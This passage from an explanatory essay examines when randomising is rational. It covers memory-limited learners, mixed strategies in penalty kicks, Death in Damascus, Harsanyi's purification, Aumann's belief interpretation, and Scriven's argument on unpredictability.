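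A deterministic machine with two states cannot wait 30 flips. If heads comes up while it is guessing 90, it must either always go back, which loses the record of the tails at once, or never go back. Counting a fixed number of heads before returning would take more states. A randomised machine with two states can instead go back with a small probability at each heads, which makes the wait about the right length on average without counting.

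Here too, Kuhn's theorem doesn't let us replace the randomised machine with a lottery over deterministic machines of the same size. A lottery over deterministic machines could reproduce the randomised machine's behaviour for any fixed number of flips, but those machines would need more than two states. A lottery over deterministic two-state machines cannot be more accurate than the most accurate machine in it.

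### How much memory randomising saves

Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, gives a formula for the lowest long-run error that randomised machines with m states can approach when two hypotheses are equally likely:

1/(γ^((m−1)/2) + 1).

γ measures how strongly single observations can favour opposing hypotheses. In Icard's example, heads is 1.1 times as likely with the 99 coin as with the 90 coin, and tails is 0.1 times as likely, so γ = 1.1/0.1 = 11. The error is 23 per cent with two states, about 8 per cent with three, and under 3 per cent with four.

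The memory saved by randomising can be arbitrarily large. In *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, Hellman and Cover (1971) proved that for any number of states there are problems on which every deterministic machine of that size does little better than guessing, while a randomised machine with two states is almost always right. Hellman's later result seems to conflict with this. For any given problem, a fixed number of extra bits of memory is enough for a deterministic machine to do better than the best randomised one, however large the randomised machine is.

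The two results are compatible because the number of extra bits depends on the problem but does not grow with the size of the machine. Some problems require a great many extra bits, so the loss can be severe for a machine with very little memory, though it is negligible for one with a large memory. Hellman added that a digital computer has no natural source of randomness, so randomising might itself use memory.

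A free clock, which lets a machine's rule depend on the number of observations so far without using memory to store that number, also changes the results drastically. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023) report in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* that a machine with such a clock can distinguish two hypotheses with only three states and an arbitrarily small error. They call such results absurd and exclude free clocks from their survey, because a real machine must store the count somewhere.

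Randomising can also help with tasks that don't involve guessing a hidden cause. Icard imagines a restaurant owner who wants to know how many different people visited in a year but has no room for a list of names. The owner can assign each person a random number between 0 and 1 by a fixed rule, so that a returning customer always gets the same number, and store only the smallest number so far. With n different customers, the smallest number is typically around 1/n, so dividing 1 by it gives a rough estimate of n. No deterministic method with so little memory comes close to the right answer for every possible sequence of customers.

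### Exploration

A learner may also randomise to find out what its options are worth. A diner who has found a good dish can keep ordering it or try something that may be better. Icard describes a simple rule in which the diner chooses each dish with a probability proportional to how good they expect it to be. The diner then mostly orders dishes that seem good but eventually tries the others. On a last visit, the diner has no reason to explore, since they will have no chance to use what they learn.

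This is a weaker case for randomising than the two-state guesser. A diner who had a probability for every way the meals might turn out could calculate the best sequence of orders, and some deterministic sequence would be at least as good as any random one. But such exact calculations quickly become infeasible. Icard advises randomising when there is no more time to think and the best option found so far involves randomising.

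### The dispute over noise

The physicist E. T. Jaynes claimed, in a sentence that Icard quotes, that every randomised method has a non-randomised rival that gets better results from the same data "but requires more thinking". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, took a similar position in a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. According to *The Power of Noise*, an essay written in reply, Yudkowsky accepts randomising against a superintelligent adversary, but thinks that in other cases one should work out how likely the different circumstances are and choose the best method for them, instead of preparing for the worst case.

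A hypothetical experiment supports this view. Suppose a researcher will treat two of four patients and is certain that only one trait could affect the result. Two of the patients have that trait, so the researcher should put one of them in each group. Choosing which patients to treat at random would put both in the same group a third of the time. The case for randomised trials depends on the researcher not knowing which traits matter.

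*The Power of Noise* accepts that a deterministic method is best for anyone who has a probability distribution over the circumstances, but argues that insisting on determinism is often bad engineering. Programmers build software from parts that should work on any permitted input. If a part works well only when its inputs follow a certain distribution, nobody can check that condition from a single input, and every part that supplies those inputs has to meet it. A randomised method can perform well on every input without assuming a distribution.

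Another of the essay's examples is a trade that involves neither an adversary nor poor memory. A seller values an item at $800, and a buyer values it at $1,000 but has only $500. They can agree that the buyer pays $450 for a 50 per cent chance of receiving the item, and each gains $50 on average. Two people who trusted each other could use any event that both considered 50 per cent likely, but if they toss a coin, they don't have to compare beliefs.

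Computer scientists call the precise version of this question P versus BPP. Suppose a randomised program is almost certain to solve a problem correctly, whatever the input, in a time that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Can some deterministic program also solve the problem within such a limit? Most researchers believe so, but nobody has proved it. Icard concludes that speed is unlikely to justify randomising. *The Power of Noise* replies that if randomness were plainly useless, the question would have been easy to settle. It also expects any proof to rely on generating numbers that pass for random, which differs from Yudkowsky's advice to study which inputs are likely.

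Icard's memory argument answers Jaynes more directly. The best two-state guesser randomises, even if its designer has unlimited time to think and knows every probability. A machine with enough memory to count every tails would do better without randomising, because it would eventually identify the coin almost perfectly. Jaynes's claim therefore holds for the guesser only if the designer is allowed to add memory. Icard considers a limit on memory unavoidable, because any real agent receives far more data than it can store.

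## Whether a player who randomises acts for a reason

A penalty kicker facing a keeper who dives left one time in three scores with probability 0.767 on either side. This follows from the indifference property, and it raises a doubt about whether a player can randomise for a purpose. People who act for a reason can normally say what makes their act better than the alternatives, but a kicker whose random draw comes out "left" can't say what makes kicking left better than kicking right.

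### The indifference objection

The doubt applies to the choice of probabilities as well as to the single kick. Every mix of the two kicks also scores with probability 0.767 against this keeper, so a kicker who goes left one time in three does no better than one who tosses a fair coin or always goes right. Yet the game is in equilibrium only if the kicker goes left with probability one third. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, concludes that even a player who knows that the others are playing their parts of a mixed equilibrium has no positive reason to play their own part.

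The philosopher Allan Gibbard described the same oddity in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (1992), his comments on a paper by Edward McClennen. He calls a strategy self-ratifying if a player who knows they are adopting it will rationally think that it offers the best prospects. Suppose the kicker expects the keeper to have foreseen the kicker's strategy. A kicker who settles on always going right then expects a dive to the right, and would do better to go left. A kicker who settles on a fair coin expects a dive to the left, and would do better to go right every time. Only the one-third mix still looks best to a kicker who has adopted it. But it is only weakly self-ratifying, because every other strategy looks equally good to that kicker.

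According to Gibbard, McClennen accepted the standard solution of zero-sum games but thought that the reasoning that people use against nature could not support it. He attributed the difficulty to the presence of a rational opponent. Gibbard replied with an example that has no opponent. In it, a gene makes smoking cause cancer and also makes people reckless enough to smoke when they know the danger. You enjoy smoking a little and very much want to avoid cancer. Deciding to smoke is evidence that you have the gene and should stop, while deciding to abstain is evidence that you could smoke safely.

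Now suppose you can choose any probability p of smoking, and the higher the p you choose, the more likely you are to have the gene. As an invented example, suppose the probability of having the gene equals p, and smoking is worth 1 without the gene and −9 with it. For someone who has settled on p, the expected value of smoking is 1 − 10p and the value of abstaining is 0. These are equal at p = 0.1, so that is the only self-ratifying choice, and again only weakly. Gibbard concludes that such cases arise when a person's choice is evidence about something the choice cannot affect.

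### What the keeper can foresee

Gibbard defends his test, which seems to require a keeper who reads minds, by separating two claims that are easy to confuse. A kicker who assumes that both players will work out the one rational way to play may reasonably think "if I am going to go right, the keeper expects me to". It doesn't follow that "if I were to go right, the keeper would have expected it". If going left is the rational choice, the keeper expects left and would be surprised if the kicker went right.

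He gives the example of a person who has won prizes of $58 and $67 and can collect them only by marking the correct total on a multiple-choice test. Someone reliable at arithmetic can truly say "if I am going to conclude that the total is $130, then it is $130". But they would be foolish to rely on that and mark $130 because they would rather have $130 than $125.

The first claim is enough to rule out the pure strategies. If always going right were the rational strategy, the keeper would know this and dive right, and going right would no longer be the kicker's best response. Always going right therefore can't be the rational strategy. The same argument rules out every other probability except one third. This is a reason of a sort for the exact probability, but an indirect one, because it doesn't show that the kicker would do worse by using a different probability this time.

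The argument also assumes that only one strategy is rational, and Gibbard ends by doubting this. If several choices are equally rational, a keeper could know everything about the kicker's situation and still not know what the kicker will do. Gibbard imagines two players, Dick and Jane, who cannot randomise. They can still be in equilibrium if Dick is unsure whether Jane is the type who will do A or B, and assigns the right probability to each. Jane may then choose any mix, or simply do A, so she no longer has to match exact probabilities. Gibbard admits that he does not know how to work this into a fully satisfactory theory. Harsanyi's purification theorem is one way to do so.

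### The Bayesian argument

A broader objection does not depend on equilibrium. A Bayesian assigns a probability to every relevant possibility and chooses the option with the highest expected utility, meaning the highest expected payoff when payoffs measure how much the person values each result. Suppose the kicker believes that the keeper will dive left with probability q. A kicker who goes left with probability p then scores with probability

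p(0.9 − 0.4q) + (1 − p)(0.7 + 0.2q) = 0.7 + 0.2q + p(0.2 − 0.6q).

For any fixed q this is a straight line in p, so it is highest at one of its ends. Always going left is best if q is below 1/3, and always going right is best if it is above 1/3. If q is exactly 1/3, the line is flat.

Icard gives the general version. If a person has a probability P(s) for each state of the world s, and U(a, s) is the utility of act a in that state, a mix that gives each act the probability δ(a) has the value

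Σₛ P(s) Σₐ δ(a) U(a, s).

The expected payoff of a mixed strategy is linear in the probabilities δ(a), so some pure choice is always at least as good as the mix. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who thinks rock is slightly more likely than the other two moves, and those two equally likely, should play only paper. Zollman adds that someone who mixes chooses to know less about their own next act than they could, and in ordinary decision theory nobody has a reason to seek ignorance.

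Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, make what Icard describes as perhaps the most forceful argument for treating an opponent's move like any other uncertain event. Game theorists might object that an opponent is not like the weather. On Kadane and Larkey's Bayesian view, the player should use everything they know about the opponent to assign a probability to each move, and then choose the best response. When they applied this view to games, they found that the distinction between zero-sum and other games no longer seemed important, and that it mattered more whether the players would meet once or repeatedly.

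The game theorist John Harsanyi objected, in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), that this discards the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. He added that game theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they do not expect full rationality. *Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior* lists a further reply from each side in the same year.

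Harsanyi's point affects what the kicker should believe. If both players are rational and know it, the kicker has grounds for believing that q is 1/3, and a Bayesian who ignores those grounds is making a mistake. But a kicker who believes this is indifferent between left and right, so the first objection still applies. Harsanyi's reply therefore supports using equilibrium to predict what an opponent will do, but it doesn't give the kicker a reason to randomise.

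The economist Robert Aumann raised a more practical doubt in a 1987 paper that Icard quotes. He found it hard to accept that "serious people would base important decisions on the flip of a coin". Courts seem to share this view. *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions* (Shao, 2025) mentions a New York judge who tossed a coin to choose between jail sentences of 20 and 30 days. His critics objected to the coin toss, not the sentence. But the prisoner was not trying to predict the judge's decision, so their criticism has little bearing on penalty kicks or poker, where opponents do try to predict each other.

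### A reason for the policy

A kicker who is asked why a particular ball went left can say only that the draw came out that way. But they can give a reason for using a draw with a one-third chance of left, because a keeper who learned that they used any other probabilities could save more shots. On this view, the kicker has a reason for the policy, the rule by which they choose a side, but not for the individual move. Similarly, a night guard has a good reason to vary the times of the rounds but none for starting tonight at 2.10 instead of 2.25.

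This answers the complaint about the single kick, but it justifies the exact probability only if the keeper responds to the policy. The Bayesian calculation holds q fixed while p varies. If the keeper learns p and makes the best response, the kicker gets only the payoff that p guarantees, which is highest at p = 1/3. A Bayesian who expects such a keeper should therefore strictly prefer p = 1/3 to any other probability. Icard excludes cases like this from his main question because the benefit of randomising in them is trivial, but they are the cases for which von Neumann designed his solution.

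Zollman describes how an opponent might come to respond this way without reading minds. Poker players may face each other for decades. If a player had to keep one strategy for a whole career, the others would eventually learn it and counter it. In practice both sides adapt, but one may adapt faster. According to Zollman, the professional Annie Duke had this problem with Erik Seidel, who knew her play well and adjusted to each change she made. She deliberately adopted a strategy that minimised her maximum loss, and beat him. One win is weak evidence that the strategy was better, but she had a clear reason for using it.

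Gibbard makes the same point with ampeh, a game that girls play in Ghana. Both players clap and jump, landing on one foot, and one tries to match the other's foot while the other tries to avoid a match. In his example, two robots play by fixed programs that each can inspect. The matcher would always win if it could predict the other robot in time, and always lose if the other robot could predict it in time, so at least one of them must fail to predict the other, and a more powerful program could beat it. A robot with a true source of randomness can't be beaten this way, because extra computing power doesn't help an opponent predict its next jump.

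The case is weaker for a single kick against a stranger. The keeper has had no chance to learn the policy, and a kicker who has an opinion about q can act on it. The mix still gives the highest guaranteed chance of scoring, but Zollman points out that someone who only maximises expected utility has no separate reason to value safety. A kicker who wants the guarantee for its own sake needs some further principle.

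Sometimes someone other than the player has the reason for the policy. Zollman gives the example of a bar that is pleasant unless too many people go on the same night. A community could adopt a rule that everyone goes with a certain probability. The rule is simple and treats everyone alike, whereas a list of who may go would be hard to communicate and seem unfair. At equilibrium, though, each person is indifferent between going and staying at home, so the community's reason for adopting the rule does not give any individual a reason to follow it.

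### Intentional under a description

A reason for a policy of randomising can also be a reason for an individual kick, depending on how the kick is described. The philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson held that an act is intentional under some descriptions and not others. In one of Davidson's examples, someone flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. This is a single act, but the reason for turning on the light is not a reason for alerting the prowler. The kick can likewise be described as "following the draw" or "kicking left", and the wish to be unpredictable is a reason for it under the first description.

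The comparison is imperfect, because the kicker knows that the ball is going left and aims it there. Anscombe's account fits better, since she held that an act can be intentional even if the agent, asked why they did it, answers "for no particular reason". On this view, the kicker goes left intentionally, to follow the draw, and has no other reason to prefer left to right. This shows that a random move can be part of purposeful behaviour, but not which draw the kicker should use.

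### Picking and choosing

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser (1977) distinguished picking from choosing. A shopper facing a row of identical tins has a reason to take a tin but no reason to take any particular one. The shopper picks a tin, whereas someone who prefers one brand chooses it. Some writers have denied that anyone is ever in the shopper's position. Zollman quotes Montaigne's opinion that some difference between two things, however slight, always attracts us to one of them. But in the penalty game, a kicker who believes that the keeper is using the equilibrium probabilities can only pick.

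A person can rationally pick left without a reason to prefer it. If that were irrational, a shopper faced with identical tins would have to leave without one. But people can pick in any way they like, so the distinction between picking and choosing gives no special support to using a coin. As Zollman notes, Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser observed that a coin doesn't reduce the number of options. With a coin available, someone torn between two acts also has to consider every possible mix of them.

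Shao reports another objection, from Eugene Chislenko. Before tossing a coin to settle a tie, a person has to decide which coin to use and which option each face stands for. They can't settle all of this by further tosses, so they must have some other way of picking, which they could have used to settle the original tie. This is convincing for the shopper but not for the kicker, whose other ways of picking may be easy for the keeper to predict. The kicker can decide by habit which two faces of a die will mean "left", and even a keeper who knows which they are can't tell which side the roll will select. The political theorist Peter Stone has defended lotteries partly because they keep bad reasons out of a decision as well as good ones. For the kicker, a bad reason would be a preference that the keeper has noticed.

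Shao argues that tossing a coin can be better than other ways of picking, even without an opponent, because it reduces regret. People feel less responsible for a result they left to chance, and they cannot be sure that deciding without the coin would have turned out better. Suppose you want to eat at the better of two restaurants but can't remember which it is. The better one is worth 10 and the other 5, so the expected utility of choosing either is 7.5 minus an allowance for possible regret. If the coin makes regret less likely or less intense, tossing it has the highest expected utility.

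The coin may be the best choice even when the options are unequal. If you are 51 per cent confident that restaurant A is better, A is worth 7.55 before regret, B is worth 7.45 and the coin is worth 7.50. The coin is best if the amount subtracted for regret is more than 0.05 smaller than A's and less than 0.05 larger than B's. Shao calls this second case more tentative and has no measurements of regret. The argument avoids the Bayesian objection by including regret in the payoffs. A toss then no longer leads to the same results as a direct choice, because a bad dinner is less upsetting after a toss. This gives a reason to use a coin, but it is unrelated to the one-third probability that protects a kicker.

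### Obeying the coin

The Bayesian argument needs a single value of q. Suppose the kicker thinks only that q lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6. Under one rule for such cases, maxmin expected utility, people judge each option by its lowest expected payoff within the range. The probability of scoring could be as low as 0.66 going left and 0.74 going right, but with the one-third mix it is 0.767 whatever q is. Any other mix has a lower minimum, so the kicker strictly prefers to randomise with exactly this probability.

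But if the draw comes out left, the kicker knows no more about the keeper than before, so by this rule kicking left is still worth only 0.66 and kicking right 0.74, and the kicker would now prefer to go right or draw again. Zollman regards this as the central difficulty for every theory on which people strictly prefer a mix to the moves in it. They would rather not learn the result, and when they do, they may wish they had chosen differently. The difficulty does not arise in ordinary expected-utility theory, where people mix only between options they value equally and so have no reason either to disobey the draw or to obey it.

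Von Neumann's guarantee leads to the same problem if the kicker recalculates after the draw. A kick to the left guarantees only 0.5 and a kick to the right guarantees 0.7, so a kicker who prepares for the worst again will ignore a draw of "left". But a kicker who always does this will always go right, and so lose the higher guarantee of the mix. In a long series against an observant keeper, this is a good reason to obey every draw. The reason is much weaker on the last kick of a career, because the keeper has no later kicks in which to exploit disobedience.

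*Mixed strategies and preference for randomization in games with ambiguity averse agents* (Calford, 2020) studies players who may differ on whether randomising protects them. Rowena and Colin have agreed to meet but have forgotten which of two places they chose. If they both go to her favourite place, she gets 6; if they both go to his, she gets 3; and if they miss each other, she gets 0. She can also telephone Colin, but this is embarrassing and gives her less than 2. If Colin telephones instead, she gets 2. Her expected payoff is 2 whatever Colin does if she goes to her favourite place with probability 1/3 and to his with probability 2/3.

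The mix therefore seems better than telephoning. But suppose one place requires a cocktail dress and the other casual clothes. Rowena then has to draw before she gets dressed, and once she is dressed she is as uncertain about Colin as she was before. Calford represents her attitude by a number δ, which is 1 if she thinks the draw fully protects her and 0 if she thinks it gives no protection. If she has no idea what Colin will do, the mix is worth 2δ to her, so she should telephone if δ is low.

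In an earlier experiment by Calford, 28 per cent of the subjects in one role chose a safe option that makes sense only if δ is at most 8/11. If those subjects were maximising utility as the model assumes, they didn't regard a random draw as complete protection.

### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and William Harper introduced a problem in 1978 that resembles the kicker's, but with the player's life at stake. A traveller in Damascus learns that Death has an appointment with them tomorrow, either there or in Aleppo. Death has already chosen the city by predicting where the traveller will be, and his predictions are extremely reliable. The traveller survives if they go to the city Death didn't choose.

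A traveller who becomes confident of going to Aleppo has evidence that Death is waiting there, and so wishes to stay in Damascus, but becoming confident of staying gives the traveller evidence that Death is in Damascus. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes the traditional solutions as unstable for this kind of reason.

Now suppose the traveller has a fair coin. Death can foresee that they will toss it but not how it will land. Tossing raises the chance of survival from almost zero to one half, so the traveller seems to have a strong reason to randomise, not just permission. In evidential decision theory, the value of an act depends on how good it would be to learn that one had done it. If survival is worth 10 and dying 0, tossing the coin is worth 5 and each direct choice is worth about 0.

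Causal decision theory gives less support to tossing the coin. Its followers judge an act by what it would cause, and nothing the traveller does now can move Death. Harper's case for mixing relied on ratifiability, the requirement that an option should still look at least as good as any other to someone who has decided on it. Neither city passes this test. The coin passes if it is free, because a traveller who has decided to toss it thinks Death equally likely to be in either city, and so values all three options at 5. Harper (1986) suggested that needing mixed acts is no more a defect of this requirement than needing mixed strategies is a defect of equilibrium in zero-sum games. The comparison is apt, but it means the indifference objection applies here too, so the traveller's reason to toss the coin is as weak as the kicker's reason to mix.

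Arif Ahmed exploited this weakness in a 2014 paper, "Dicing with Death", by charging for the coin. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, an undergraduate dissertation in defence of causal decision theory, sets out the calculation. Let a be the traveller's probability that Death is in Aleppo, and let Δ be the fee. In causal terms, the options are worth

- 10(1 − a) for going to Aleppo,
- 10a for staying in Damascus,
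- 5 − Δ for tossing the coin.

The values of the first two options always add up to 10, so at least one of them is worth 5 or more. The coin is therefore never the best option, however small the fee. Ahmed thought it obvious that the traveller should pay a small fee for an even chance of survival, and concluded that causal decision theory is false.

A blog post with the same title as his paper, *Dicing with death*, replies that this leaves out what happens as the traveller deliberates. The more the traveller leans towards one city, the better the other looks, so a causal deliberator ends up exactly undecided, and something other than deliberation has to break the tie. The post quotes Harper's remark that such a deliberator "will have reasoned herself into becoming a chance device". The result then depends on which of the two chance devices Death can foresee. At first sight, the average payoffs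 are as follows:

| What Death can foresee | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 5 | 5 − Δ |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| How indecision ends, but not the coin | 0 | 5 − Δ |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's objection depends on the third row. The post argues that even there causal decision theory does not tell the traveller to remain undecided. An undecided traveller is certain to die, so any definite choice looks better than indecision. The traveller cannot settle on tossing the coin either, because someone sure of tossing it could avoid the fee and have the same chance of survival by going straight to Aleppo. According to the post, it is awkward that no choice is stable, but this does not prove that tossing the coin is rational. If tossing meant losing both arms, a traveller confident of tossing would have good reason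 to think again. The post adds that tossing does come out best if we rank the unstable options by how good each looks to someone who has settled on it.

Lu argues instead that the story is incomplete until someone explains how Death predicts so well. Once that is explained, Lu thinks, the intuition favouring the coin becomes doubtful, and a causal decision theorist may reasonably refuse to pay.

We can apply Ahmed's test to the penalty game by asking how much a kicker should give up for the use of a die. A kicker who is sure that the keeper will dive left one time in three, whatever the kicker's policy, should give up nothing. A kicker who expects the keeper to learn and exploit any policy should be willing to give up almost 0.067 goals per kick, the difference between the scoring rates guaranteed by the mix and by always going right.

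In both stories, randomising helps because the opponent can't predict the player's choice. Zollman points out that the traveller gains nothing from being unsure where they will go tomorrow. If they could decide on Aleppo without Death foreseeing it, they would be just as well off. Similarly, a kicker who has another way to stop the keeper predicting the shot doesn't need the die.

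## Unpredictable play without randomising

A kicker without a die may still be unpredictable if the choice of side depends on something the keeper cannot see. A sore ankle, for example, might make one side slightly more comfortable. The kicker then has a definite reason for choosing that side, but a keeper who doesn't know about the ankle can only assign probabilities. In 1973 Harsanyi used this idea, which game theorists call purification, to explain mixed equilibria without supposing that anyone randomises. Purification answers the indifference objection because every player strictly prefers the move they make.

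### Purification in matching pennies

Suppose each player in matching pennies has a slight private taste for one face of the coin. Even gets an extra amount a from showing heads and Odd gets an extra amount b, whether or not the coins match. A negative amount means a taste for tails. Each amount is equally likely to lie anywhere between −0.01 and 0.01 of a penny, independently of the other. Players know their own amount but only the range of the other's.

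If Even thinks that Odd will show heads with probability r, heads is worth r − (1 − r) + a = 2r − 1 + a to Even and tails is worth 1 − 2r, so Even does better with heads if a is greater than 2 − 4r. Similarly, if Odd thinks that Even will show heads with probability s, Odd does better with heads if b is greater than 4s − 2.

When r and s are both ½, both thresholds are zero, so each player follows their taste. Since half of all possible tastes favour heads, each player shows heads with probability ½, as the other expected, and the game is in equilibrium. No other pair of probabilities gives an equilibrium. If s were above ½, Odd would need a positive taste for heads before showing it, so r would be below ½. But then Even would also need a positive taste for heads, so s would be below ½, which contradicts the assumption.

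If Even has a taste of 0.004 for heads, the expected payoff is 0.004 from heads and 0 from tails, so Even plays heads. Even would be indifferent only if the taste were exactly zero, which has probability zero. Odd cannot see the taste and so faces the same probabilities as against a fair coin.

In games where the equilibrium is not fifty-fifty, players cannot just follow their tastes. Suppose the kicker and the keeper from the penalty game each have a private taste for the left, worth between −0.03 and 0.03 of a goal. If the kicker goes left with probability p and the keeper dives left with probability q, the kicker goes left when their taste is above 0.6q − 0.2, and the keeper dives left when theirs is above 0.2 − 0.6p. Solving the two conditions together gives p ≈ 0.32 and q ≈ 0.35. A kicker with a slight taste for the left still goes right unless that taste is worth more than about 0.011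 of a goal. If the tastes are ten times smaller, the probabilities are 0.332 and 0.335, and both approach one third as the tastes shrink to zero.

Harsanyi proved that in almost all games, a mixed equilibrium is the limit of pure-strategy equilibria as small private variations in the payoffs shrink to zero. These variations give the kicker a reason for each kick, and the result explains why the proportions match the equilibrium without anyone aiming for them.

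This explanation works only if the private information stays private. If Even's taste never changed, Even would show heads in every round and Odd would soon notice. Purification therefore suits games that are played once, played against a series of different opponents, or played by people whose tastes vary from one round to the next.

### A mix as the opponent's uncertainty

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, summed up Harsanyi's result as "nobody really randomizes" and went further by leaving out the private tastes. In his account of matching pennies, both players know their own move. Each assigns probability ½ to each of the other's two moves, and knows that the other does the same. The mixed strategy describes what a player's opponent believes, and the player does not have to carry it out.

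Aumann's model treats each player's choice as part of the world that the other players are uncertain about. He argued that this does not take away the players' freedom to choose, because the model takes the position of an outside observer, and including the players' choices means "only that the observer will not in general know what they want."

Aumann could then answer Kadane and Larkey. He accepted their Bayesian approach but thought, like Harsanyi, that they had ignored how rational players reason about one another. He assumed that everyone is rational, that this is common knowledge (everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on), and that players' probabilities differ only because their information differs. He proved that their choices then form a correlated equilibrium, a more general kind of equilibrium in which players may base their moves on related pieces of information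 and none can gain by departing from the move their information suggests. In a two-player zero-sum game, this allows only combinations of optimal strategies, so the probabilities in matching pennies are still fifty-fifty.

This result requires the assumption about information. Without it, two players may hold incompatible opinions. Aumann describes a zero-sum game in which both players expect to gain 3, although one player's gain is always the other's loss. He also considered mixed equilibria rather unnatural when interpreted as beliefs, because each player has to act as if they knew exactly what the others believed about them.

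The economist Ariel Rubinstein pointed out in 1991 that if a mix is only a belief, the equilibrium no longer predicts what anyone will do, because any best response to a player's beliefs is consistent with it. The belief reading doesn't ensure, for instance, that one penalty in three goes left. Purification does, but only if players' private tastes have a suitable distribution.

### Rational players who cannot learn to predict each other

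When the same two people play repeatedly, they can try to work out each other's tastes from past moves. Foster and Young (2001) proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that in some games the players can never succeed. In their example, two people play matching pennies once a day for treats. The loser buys the winner an ice cream cone if both show heads, a milk shake if both show tails, and a coke or a bag of chips if the coins differ. Neither knows how much the other likes each treat, and their tastes never change.

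The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium uses every move, once small random amounts have been added to the payoffs. These amounts are drawn once, before play begins, from a continuous range. Both players know the range, but each sees only their own amounts. They observe all past moves and are perfectly rational, meaning that they maximise their expected payoffs given their forecasts. They may discount later payoffs by any amount above zero, and they may use any rule to learn from past moves.

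A good forecast in this setting comes close to the probabilities with which the opponent intends to play, but it does not have to name the next move. Players may make occasional mistakes as long as their average squared error goes to zero. Foster and Young show that if the added amounts are small enough, with probability one at least one player never learns to predict in this sense. Play also never settles near an equilibrium.

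The argument is simplest for rational players who care only about the current round. If both intend a definite move, at least one must have forecast wrongly, because in every cell of the payoff table one player would rather switch. For both forecasts to be correct, at least one player must therefore intend to randomise, and a rational player does that only when exactly indifferent between the two moves. In the version with private tastes, this requires a = 2 − 4r. If Even's forecast r is 0.498, Even's taste for heads must be exactly 0.008. The forecast depends only on the moves so far and Even's initial beliefs, so only finitely many forecasts are possible in a given round. A taste drawn from a continuous range has zero chance of exactly matching a value that one of these forecasts requires. So neither player randomises, and at least one forecast is wrong.

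The proof is harder for patient players, because they might follow elaborate conditional plans that involve no randomising and are predictable for a while. It rules out such plans when both players forecast well. Either player can secure about zero by tossing a fair coin every day, and the two players' payoffs add up to about zero, so if both forecast well, neither can expect to earn much more than zero. But a player who was almost certain of the other's next move could earn more by winning the next round and tossing coins from then on. Both would therefore have to randomise for many rounds in a row, which again requires their payoffs to satisfy an exact equation.

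An earlier theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer seems to contradict this. They proved that rational players learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give some probability, however small, to the opponent's actual strategy. John Nachbar replied that this condition is hard to meet. Suppose each player of the treats game believes that the other shows heads with a fixed but unknown probability. Both then almost always have a slight preference for one face, which changes as the evidence builds up, so each shows heads for certain on some days and tails for certain on others. Neither is using a fixed probability, so each player's initial beliefs give no probability to the other's actual strategy.

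In a learning rule called fictitious play, each player assumes that the opponent's next move will follow the frequencies of their past moves, and plays the best response. When both players use this rule in matching pennies, the share of heads in each player's moves approaches one half. To an outsider, the record may then look like equilibrium play, although neither player randomises and neither forecasts the other's choices well.

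The published summary of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* claims only that, a positive fraction of the time, the forecast probability of some move differs substantially from the real one. The theorem also depends heavily on perfect rationality. A player who ignored differences of a thousandth of a penny could randomise over a range of forecasts, and the argument from exact indifference would not apply.

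### Someone determined not to be predicted

Foster and Young's players are unpredictable as a by-product of pursuing their prizes. The philosopher Michael Scriven considered people who aim to be unpredictable. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), he calls a chooser "contrapredictive" if they value proving the predictor wrong more than any difference between the options. He thought this was common in cards, business, love and war.

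Such a chooser can use a randomiser, so that with n options the predictor has a one in n chance of guessing correctly. But Scriven thought the chooser could do better by working out what the predictor will conclude and doing something else. With two options, tossing a coin would fool the predictor half the time, while this method would work every time. It would also give the chooser a definite reason for each choice.

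His proof assumes that the chooser knows all the predictor's information and can finish any calculation from it before the deadline. If that information implied that the chooser would take option A, the chooser would discover this and take option B. The prediction would be false, so some of the information must have been false too. True information therefore cannot imply any prediction about this choice. Scriven distinguished this from the familiar fact that announcing a forecast can upset it. A predictor can avoid that problem by keeping the forecast secret, but secrecy doesn't help when the forecast cannot be made in the first place.

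Scriven did not think this required free will in any mysterious sense. Somebody can program a computer to be contrapredictive, and once it has chosen, someone may be able to explain exactly why. He concluded that determinism does not imply that everything is predictable in principle.

He also denied that a predictor could avoid being proved wrong by forecasting only proportions. If the forecast is that the chooser will take one of two options 30 per cent of the time, the chooser can take it 70 per cent of the time. This works for someone who cares only about falsifying forecasts, but if a penalty kicker changed the proportion of kicks to each side just to refute a forecast, the keeper could exploit the change.

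Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied that Scriven's proof rests on an unstated assumption that the predictor and the chooser, whom they call the avoider, can both have enough computing power at once. The predictor's failure is interesting only if it had enough power to predict the choice, and the avoider needs enough to duplicate the predictor's calculation. But how much each needs depends on how much the other needs.

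Suppose, for example, that predicting an avoider takes more steps than the avoider can perform, because the predictor has to work through the avoider's reasoning. Suppose too that the avoider needs more steps to duplicate the prediction than the predictor can perform. They can't both finish, because each would need to have more steps available than the other. If the predictor has more, the prediction is ready before the avoider can discover it, and the prediction comes true. If the avoider has more, the predictor runs out of time and has to guess.

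For any given avoider there may be a predictor powerful enough to succeed, and for any given predictor there may be an avoider powerful enough to escape. It doesn't follow that both can have enough power when they face each other. Lewis and Richardson compare this with an arms race, in which there may be no pair of armament levels that satisfies both countries. Giving the avoider unlimited time doesn't help, because if the avoider can have it, so can the predictor, and then neither ever stops calculating.

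They also argue that it doesn't help the predictor to work out a prediction and then reverse it to allow for the avoider's contrariness. The avoider duplicates the final prediction, however many reversals came before it.

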